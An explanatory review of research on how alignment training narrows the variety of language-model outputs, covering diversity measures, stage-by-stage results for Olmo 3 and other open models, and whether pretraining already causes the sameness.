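# Homogenisation of language-model outputs and reasoning by alignment training, and whether agent scaffolding counteracts it

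## What counts as variety in a model's outputs and reasoning?

In research on language models, homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what models write or how they reason. One of the main suspected causes is alignment, a loose term for the further training that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers can measure how much variety alignment removes and whether the loss extends beyond wording, but the results depend heavily on what they count as variety.

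*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) put each of its open questions to twenty models ten times and counted how many of the ten replies differed in substance. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, averaged 2.88 distinct replies. When asked which car was the best to get in 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the replies printed in the paper. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars, including a Honda Civic and a Volvo XC90. All eight were co-authors from one institution, so the paper treats the variety in their answers as a rough lower bound on human diversity. However, they also knew what the benchmark was for, which could have made their answers more varied than usual.

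### From text prediction to a sampled answer

Developers train a model in stages, and any stage could widen or narrow the range of its answers. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers released the data and the intermediate models as well as the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of plain text prediction on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which trains the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

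A modern base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style writing. The Olmo team, for example, continued text prediction on another 100 billion tokens, into which they deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. If that writing had already reduced the base model's variety, comparing it with its aligned descendant will miss that loss.

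Post-training is all the training a language model receives after its initial training on text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train the model to predict the next token, but on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. In preference training, people or another model rate candidate answers against each other, and developers train the model to favour the higher-rated ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. RLAIF uses ratings from an AI instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe whose last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In this stage, a program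 replaces the reward model and checks each attempt against a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests or treat them with care, does not happen at a fixed point in this sequence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives unsafe-answer rates for the smaller Olmo 3 model at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to decline, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the rate for the conversational version was 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, so a researcher cannot isolate safety training by comparing the model before and after a separate "safety stage". The order of stages also varies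 between models. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a further alignment stage. From here on, "aligned model" means any model whose post-training included preference or safety training.

After each of these stages, a model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A program draws one token, appends it and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible outputs as a tree, in which each prompt branches into continuations and training determines the probability of each branch. Two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree. Homogenisation means that probability has moved towards branches that resemble one another.

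Temperature, written T, changes those probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 1 they stay as they are. At T = 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1 and p = 0.9, the third token could never appear.

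Raising the temperature to reduce repetition also makes text less coherent, because the extra randomness affects every token, including the ones that hold a sentence together. Rios-Sialer points to findings that it adds incoherence faster than novelty. Zhang and colleagues already sampled at T = 1, which they call the best case for diversity because most commercial services default to more restrictive settings.

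All of this describes a bare model, which answers a prompt directly. A scaffold is the program around a model that supplies memory, tools, roles, planning steps or other agents, and an agent is the model and scaffold together. One of the simplest scaffolds keeps the earlier answers in the conversation and asks for a different one. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro, the variety over eight answers roughly matched that of their eight people. The models could evidently produce the alternatives. But the eight answers were no longer independent draws, and eight separate users who each started a new conversation would not get the added variety.

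### Whose variety, and variety of what

Within-model diversity is the difference among one model's repeated answers to one prompt, and between-model diversity is the difference among the answers of separate models. If ten models each recommend the same car every time, and no two recommend the same one, within-model diversity is zero and between-model diversity is as high as it could be. If the ten models are instead identical copies that each spread their recommendations evenly over ten cars, the reverse is true.

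Real models seem to be short of both. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored similarity on a scale where unrelated texts sit near 0.1 and identical ones at 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, at 0.81. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, strongly criticise that study but found a similar within-model average, 0.805, in a newer generation of fifteen models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. How to interpret these scores is a separate question, discussed below.

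The distinction also affects how models compare with people. The car example compares one model asked repeatedly with several people asked once each. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably name the same car every time, so GPT-4o's answers look monotonous only when compared with a population's, and fairly ordinary for a single adviser. Which comparison is fair depends on how the model is used, but the population comparison seems more relevant when millions of people consult the same model.

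Outputs can vary in wording, meaning or opinion. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, GPT-4o answered "Silver Mist" once and "Silvermist" twice, which differ in little except wording. Outputs vary in meaning when they give different answers, as when one describes time as a river and another as a thief. They vary in opinion when they take different stances on a question where people disagree.

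Reasoning can vary even when the conclusion is the same. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) gives the example of how children group animals. Menominee children in North America often group them by ecological relationship, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to use taxonomic categories. Two such children could put the same pair of animals together for different reasons, and a measure that looks only at final answers would score them as identical. Differences in causal beliefs can be shown with causal maps, which draw factors as nodes and causal claims as arrows, and comparing these maps requires separate measures. For example, two residents may agree that traffic has got worse, but one draws an arrow to it from new housing and the other from cancelled buses.

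"Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man" are close in wording but far apart in meaning. Rios-Sialer concludes from cases like this that diversity has no meaning until someone specifies the lens used to judge it. That seems right, and it implies that a study that finds no loss of vocabulary and a study that finds a large loss of ideas may both be correct about the same model.

### Measures

The measure that takes the least compute is the number of different two- or three-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences. It detects verbatim repetition, but paraphrases of the same answer can easily score as variety. Zhang and colleagues tried several standard scores of textual overlap and found that they diverged from human judgements of whether two answers really differed.

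Embedding similarity, the scale used in the *Artificial Hivemind* figures above, is meant to compare the content of texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, and texts with related content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Averaging this cosine over all pairs of texts gives one figure for the whole set.

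It is hard to know what counts as a high similarity score. Jiang and colleagues offered one reference point, pairs of answers to different prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they call it only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, an answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief should already look fairly similar, because both are short, about time and in a chatbot's register. The median score for such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Responses in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Still, an average of 0.8 is weak evidence that a model produces few distinct ideas, and no one has yet validated a replacement measure at the scale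 on which people now make these claims.

A more direct approach is to group answers by meaning and count the groups. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as the same if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. For example, a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs by hand, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so counts based on it contain some error whichever figure is correct. The 2.88 for GPT-4o is a count of this kind.

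Counting clusters ignores their sizes. Ten answers that split nine to one and ten that split five and five both make two clusters, though the second set is plainly more varied. Entropy takes the shares into account. If a fraction p of the answers falls into each cluster, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over clusters, in units called nats. It is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out. Nats mean little to most readers, so it helps to take the exponential, exp(H). This is the effective number of answers: how many equally likely answers would give the same spread. Ecologists use the same quantity to count species.

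Suppose seven of ten answers share one meaning, two share another and one has a third. The entropy is H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. The exponential of that is about 2.2, so the set is as varied as one with about 2.2 equally common meanings.

| How ten answers fall | Meanings | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
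| 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 1.61 | 5 |

The effective number of answers in a sample of ten cannot exceed ten, however varied the source, so figures from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable. Different distributions can also have the same effective number. A value near two may mean two equally common answers, or one dominant answer and several rare ones, and the two cases need different remedies. In the second case, the model already produces alternatives that a better prompt could draw out.

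### A rich answer and a varied set of answers

Complexity is how many considerations a line of thought weighs, how many steps it takes and how many links it draws between them. Diversity is how much several lines of thought differ. Complexity is a property of a single answer and diversity of a set of answers, so either can be high while the other is low. A model that writes the same subtle twelve-step argument ten times shows great complexity but no diversity, with an effective number of one. Ten people who each name a different car without giving it much thought show high diversity but little complexity.

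Ideas can improve individually while becoming less varied as a set. Sourati and colleagues describe experiments on creative ideas in which people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people without it, but the ideas of different participants became more alike. Someone grading each idea separately would have reported an improvement and missed the loss of variety, which is visible only when the ideas are compared with each other.

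Variety within a single answer is easy to mistake for variety across answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 responses, concentrated in five of the fifteen models, listed several metaphors rather than one. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, so most of the apparent diversity came from variety within single answers. The same thing could happen with reasoning traces, because a longer trace has more room to mention alternatives whether or not ten traces differ from one another. Anyone claiming that a scaffold "broadens" a model's thinking therefore has to specify whether it increased variety within traces or across them.

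### Why variety matters, and when it doesn't

Some uses of a model fail without variety. A researcher who has a model stand in for survey respondents needs the spread of opinion as well as the average. Sourati and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered questionnaires on values and morals 1,000 times with substantially less variance than people show. Brainstorming also needs variety, and 15.2% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected from real users asked for ideas. Repeated sampling, in which a program draws many attempts at a problem and keeps one that works, depends on the attempts going wrong in different ways. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and they fail independently, ten attempts will include a success about 89% of the time, compared with 20% if all ten are rewordings of one attempt.

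The largest worry is that heavy reliance on a few models will make human expression and thought more uniform. Sourati and colleagues argue this in an opinion article that draws on other researchers' experiments. They start from the claim that groups whose members reason differently can outperform groups of the most able individuals. They say that models favour the most frequent patterns in their training text, which over-represents English speakers in rich countries, and that preference training further reduces stylistic variety. Users then absorb some of what models produce. In one experiment, people who wrote alongside a model engineered to be for or against social media shifted towards its stance in a later attitude survey. What people write becomes training text for later models, which reinforces the uniformity. The article distinguishes this from the uniformity that schools and books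 have always spread, because readers must work through a framework for themselves, whereas a model's output contains finished reasoning.

Experiments support the short-run effect on users but not the long-run effect, which Sourati and colleagues list among their open questions, noting the lack of longitudinal studies. Their preprint, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), partly blames narrow output on text prediction itself, which "favors high-probability continuations". The published version refers more cautiously to biases in the data that training amplifies. That caution seems warranted, because a model that predicted text perfectly, sampled at T = 1, would reproduce the spread of its training text, including rare phrases. Any narrowing beyond the data must therefore come from imperfect learning, tighter sampling or post-training.

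Schaeffer and colleagues point out that "time is a river" goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that relies on it may simply be repeating a human cliché. Testing this requires a matched set of answers that people wrote unaided. They ran a small pilot to collect some, but left the data out because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Sameness is often desirable. A question with one right answer should get that answer every time, and Zhang and colleagues name healthcare and legal help as areas where consistency is crucial. Rios-Sialer, who argues for more diversity, grants that some homogenisation is the purpose of alignment, since variation in toxicity is unwanted. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that a standard language makes coordination easier and can reduce bias against dialect speakers.

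This distinction differs from the one between fact and opinion, because a factual question can have many correct answers. Dozens of names would satisfy "Name one person who won the Fields Medal." GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of the five replies that Zhang and colleagues print, while their eight people gave seven different names. For an imaginary roll of a 20-sided die, the right target is a fair die rather than human answers. A fair die lands on 13 or higher two times in five, but six of the eight people gave a number in that range, and GPT-4o's five rolls all fell between 13 and 17.

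## How much less varied are aligned models than their base models?

OpenAI has not released the base model behind GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its monotony comes from alignment. Isolating the effect of a training stage requires checkpoints, copies of the model saved before and after that stage. Few developers publish them, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### Early comparisons

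*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, on tasks including summarisation. It measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ and how much its answers to different prompts differ, using metrics that included counts of distinct word sequences and embedding similarity. A model that used the same template for every question would score badly on the second. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarises the result as a fall in both kinds of diversity.

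O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety at each step of a typical training pipeline. They trained a series of models under controlled conditions and compared them with some publicly available ones. They also measured the variety of a model's next-token predictions separately from the variety of its finished outputs. The two can differ, because a model may give several synonyms similar probabilities at every step and still produce the same answer each time. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently. Researchers who measure tokens may therefore attribute a loss of variety to a different training stage than those who measure answers, a problem that has arisen in later work.

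### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence. They followed three lineages of Olmo 3, all descended from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

The Think lineage writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million synthetic traces from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct lineage answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think model and had a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lineages then had DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The six RL-Zero models went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning.

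The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, ranging from maths and code to news summaries, stories and contested questions of value. Most tasks had 500 prompts. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and measured only the final answers, excluding any reasoning traces. Their main measure was embedding distance, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The base model would probably have varied more at temperature 1, the setting its makers recommend.

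The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost a large further share during DPO. Some cases differed from this pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, and reinforcement learning then removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's value.

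Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, an effective number of answers that requires no clustering. It applies the exp(H) formula to the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix divided by the number of answers. With two answers of cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. Unrelated answers (c = 0) give a score of 2, identical answers give 1, and a similarity of 0.8 gives about 1.4. Over 16 answers, the average score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. On story prompts it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The score uses the same embeddings as the distances, so it restates that result in more intuitive units but doesn't independently confirm it.

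Wording on story prompts became more varied, even though content became less varied. A count of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model. Part of that rise may be an artefact, since a base model that repeats itself within a single story would also get a low score.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are logically neutral, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, embedding distance in the Think lineage fell by 78%, but the logical score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. The Instruct model scored 0.95. Taken at face value, these results mean the Think model's answers still express conflicting positions, but in very similar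 language. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the answers reflect a real range of positions or are just incoherent.

### How much of the loss is lost error?

Some of the variety that training removes is worth losing. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of its first attempts right and the finished Think model about 93%. Answers can be wrong in many ways, so eliminating wrong ones makes a set of answers more uniform even if the model can still produce as many different correct solutions as before.

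Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance among correct answers alone. In the Think lineage on GSM8K, the distance fell from 0.172 to 0.051 among all answers and from 0.135 to 0.050 among correct ones, so most of the loss of variety remains when wrong answers are excluded. They estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, where prompts set checkable rules such as a format, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The HumanEval estimate is uncertain because the base model solved few of the problems, leaving few correct answers to compare.

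Stories have no correct answer to filter by, but a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. An aligned model is therefore better for a reader who wants one good story, but it may not be better for an editor who wants sixteen different ones.

### Training data, method or answer format?

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different points, which suggests that the method alone does not determine when variety is lost. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. Two related teacher models wrote all the Think traces, and a model trained to imitate such a narrow set of examples will produce a narrow set of answers.

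The best support for this comes from the Instruct lineage, which starts from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, on broader data, the loss was only 38%. Still, the two datasets differ in much besides the number of sources. The Instruct data dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of function-calling, in which a model invokes outside software. Retraining on almost any new data might also restore some variety. According to the paper's text, Think lost more than Instruct at this stage on all 15 tasks, but in its appendix Instruct lost more on two of them, IFEval and WildBench.

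Changing the data directly would be a better test, but Karouzos and colleagues leave that to future work. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the sources of synthetic training data in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* and found that more diverse sources can preserve the breadth of a fine-tuned model's output. That makes the explanation based on training data more plausible. But Instruct, which had the broader data, still finished slightly less varied than Think, because DPO removed most of the variety it had regained. In Olmo 3, the data seem to have affected when variety was lost more than how much remained.

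RL-Zero seems to be the exception, keeping 93% of the base model's variety. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce variety, because the RL-Zero models behave much like the base model in general, and training that changes a model so little would probably preserve its variety too. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, and the judge rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

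Karouzos and colleagues then tested whether writing a reasoning trace narrows the answers. They inserted an empty trace into the Think models, which forced them to answer at once. If writing the trace were responsible, variety should have returned. It barely changed on 12 of the 15 tasks, where distance rose or fell by less than 0.06. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that suppressing the trace does not restore variety on any task.

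The conclusion about weights holds for most tasks, but results in the paper's appendix contradict it for summaries. Without the trace, the finished Think model's distance on Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. A third summarisation task showed a smaller recovery. The summaries also got worse. The judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to reference summaries 38% of the time with the trace but only 12.5% without it, so some of the recovered variety is probably error.

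This test also doesn't cover every aspect of format. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who attribute some of the collapse to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's.

### The branching factor

Embedding distance compares finished answers. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) instead measured how many realistic choices a model has at each token, which they call the branching factor.

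The calculation starts with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position in a text. Adding up these entropies along the text, and averaging over the texts the model might write, gives the entropy H of the whole output. Dividing by the number of tokens N gives an average per token, and the exponential turns that into a number of choices:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

Suppose a model writes three tokens. The probabilities for the first are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. The second is certain, which gives 0, and the third is an even choice between two tokens, which gives 0.69. The average is 0.50 nats, so the branching factor is e^0.50, or about 1.6. The name comes from the tree of possible texts. If every point in the tree split into B equally likely branches, there would be B^N texts of length N. The branching factor is the B that gives this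 even tree the same overall spread as the real, uneven one.

Even a small branching factor allows many different texts. A factor of 1.2 is equivalent to about 80 million equally likely texts of 100 tokens, and doubling it to 2.4 gives about 10^38. Most of those texts would differ only in trivial ways, so the branching factor on its own is a poor measure of how many distinct ideas a model can produce.

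Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled texts per prompt, at T = 1 and p = 0.9. For long texts, they saved computation by using the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as a text gets longer. A finite sample misses rare continuations, so they advise treating the absolute values as lower bounds. The values also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so only comparisons between models with the same vocabulary are meaningful.

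The study compared base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news writing, stories, writing with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. Alignment typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the drop could be larger, from about 12 choices in a base model to 1.2 in its aligned version. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt detail did.

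However, the gap can be very small. On science and maths exam questions, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and 1.28 for its aligned version. The low temperature, constrained task and worked examples had already narrowed the base model's outputs.

In both base and aligned models, the branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because the earlier text constrains what can come next. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's own opening with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again in both kinds of model. Alignment lowered the starting level and made the early decline steeper.

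An aligned model's low branching factor helps explain why changing the sampling settings affects it so little. On the same exam questions, Yang and colleagues moved from T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 to T = 1 with no top-p cut-off. The large base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the aligned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%, because the looser settings gave it few new tokens to choose from. This helps reliability, but raising the temperature will probably produce few new ideas.

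### Repeated answers and lost uncertainty

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) studied a practical problem caused by this concentration. A common way to detect a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers disagree, they are probably guesses. Semantic entropy, one version of this method, groups the answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups.

The method works only if some of the answers disagree. If all ten fall into one group, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. If every question gets an uncertainty score of zero, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the method works elsewhere.

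Liu drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. To isolate the effect of alignment training, Liu compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, on the first 200 questions. The rate was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned one.

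That contrast is striking, but the exact rates are much less certain. Liu grouped answers by the overlap of their two-character sequences, merging any pair with an overlap of at least 0.4. Grouping by embeddings instead raised the rate from 40% to 79%. Embeddings make any two short answers to the same question look similar, so the higher figure probably counts some real differences as repetition. Liu also reports that the rate rose from 28% to 55% as the overlap threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the rule as described, a higher threshold can only split groups and lower the rate, so either the rule or those figures must be wrong.

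The rate also varies with answer length. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% with answers of up to 40 tokens to 8% with answers of up to 200. Liu reports 33.5% on 200 questions at the same 200-token limit, and it is unlikely that both figures are typical. The rate also differs widely between models. It is 5.5% for the aligned LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, so sampling from those models would still reveal some disagreement on nearly every question.

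For the questions where sampling fails, Liu suggests using the entropy of the model's token probabilities within a single answer. A model may give the same answer every time and still be less certain of some tokens than of others. On the affected factual questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, slightly better than chance. On GSM8K it scored 0.724, but counting the tokens in the answer scored 0.849.

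### Which stage is responsible?

Two studies of models other than Olmo 3 also split the loss of variety by training stage. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on 11 story plots, using both OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and a public RLHF pipeline, RLHFlow. Liu measured token entropy on TruthfulQA, using Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B.

| Lineage | Measure | Fall at supervised fine-tuning | Fall at DPO |
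|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| RLHFlow | Branching factor | 42% | 4% |
| Zephyr | Token entropy | 10% | 24% |

The RLHFlow and Zephyr percentages are shares of the base model's value. In RLHFlow, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and to 2.17 after DPO. Using reinforcement learning on a reward model instead of DPO also gave 2.17. A version that repeated DPO on the model's own newly generated outputs kept slightly more variety.

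All of these lineages ended up less varied than their base models. On average both stages contributed, but which contributed more differs across lineages and studies. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in Olmo 3 Think, the smaller OLMo 2 and RLHFlow. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) also attributes the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning. DPO caused more of the loss in the larger OLMo 2 and in Zephyr, and Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing.

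Liu goes further and concludes that DPO causes the collapse while supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity, but the evidence for this is thin. Of 200 questions, the number with a single repeated answer rose from none in Zephyr's base model to three (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and eight (4.0%) after DPO. In Tulu 3, another open lineage, the final number was one in 200. The measure also counts only total collapse, so it would not have changed if supervised fine-tuning had cut the typical question from nine distinct answers to two.

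Differences in measurement can't explain everything, because the two sizes of OLMo 2 give different results on the same measure and the same prompts. Chance may explain some of the difference, since there were only 11 plots. The order of training probably matters too, since a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. DPO reduced variety by 4% in Olmo 3 Think, which had little left, and by 23% in Instruct, which had more. A percentage for DPO therefore describes its effect only after a particular round of supervised fine-tuning.

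In the Think lineage, training to imitate two teacher models removed 62% of the variety before any preference training began. On this evidence, preference training is not the only thing that makes models repetitive. To separate the effects of the stages properly, a study would have to run DPO on models that start with equal variety or swap the training data between lineages, and none of these stage-by-stage comparisons did either.

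## How much of the sameness was there before alignment?

Comparisons of checkpoints before and after alignment use the base model's variety as the baseline for measuring what alignment removed. This could overstate the effect of alignment in two ways. A base model may already favour a few answers whenever a prompt makes it write like an assistant. Some of its variety may also come from incoherent text that isn't worth keeping.

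### An early mistake about RLHF

A 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, did much to spread the belief that RLHF makes models repetitive. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It used "mode collapse" to mean a drastic bias towards particular outputs. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 said there was no one answer, in almost the same words each time, even at temperature 1. It often assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42.

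Janus argued that this sameness was more than the effect of a lower temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the model stopped giving its stock answer. When janus changed the wording partway through an answer, the model usually adapted for a sentence or two and then produced much the same ending.

The post attributed its observations of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, but janus later added a correction saying that multiple credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train the model that way. The observations still stood, but RLHF could no longer explain them. Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had challenged the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

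Janus did this work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and on some prompts the RLHF model's probabilities were more spread out than the base model's. The post suggested that this was because RLHF usually penalises a model for moving far from its original probabilities, which limits how much their entropy can fall, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

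This was weak evidence that RLHF did not cause the sameness. It came from a handful of prompts, mostly about random integers, and the first version used the wrong base model. The post also acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower-entropy, less well-calibrated probabilities after RLHF. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than its predecessor's and argued that token entropy could miss this.

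According to the Conjecture post, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, so people's ratings still determined what it imitated. The episode shows that a model can become very repetitive without RLHF, but it doesn't rule out a role for human preferences.

### Base models that answer like assistants

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness begins in pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models, at two sizes each. The average embedding similarity among a model's answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 in the finished models. Largely the same prompts produced the most uniform answers after fine-tuning and after later stages.

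DPO and reinforcement learning together removed between 13% and 34% of the variety that remained after supervised fine-tuning, measured as embedding distance, though Fortier and colleagues call this later increase in sameness modest. The losses were larger in the two Tulu models. The comparison left out base models, which need special prompts to give coherent answers, so it cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning created the sameness or exposed what was already there.

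To test how much sameness was there before alignment, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is what the topic is compared to, such as a river. They excluded the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the vehicles they were studying from the 30 metaphors, so the training examples could not directly teach the model that time is a river. Even so, when they sampled 100 metaphors per topic, the most common vehicle accounted for 39% of answers on average, and for time it was a river. That preference presumably came from pretraining.

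Fortier and colleagues then tried to implant preferences by adding one metaphor per topic to the training data. If the new metaphor used the vehicle (the thing the topic is compared to) that the model already favoured, its average share rose from 39% to 69%. If it used the sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich", at all. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

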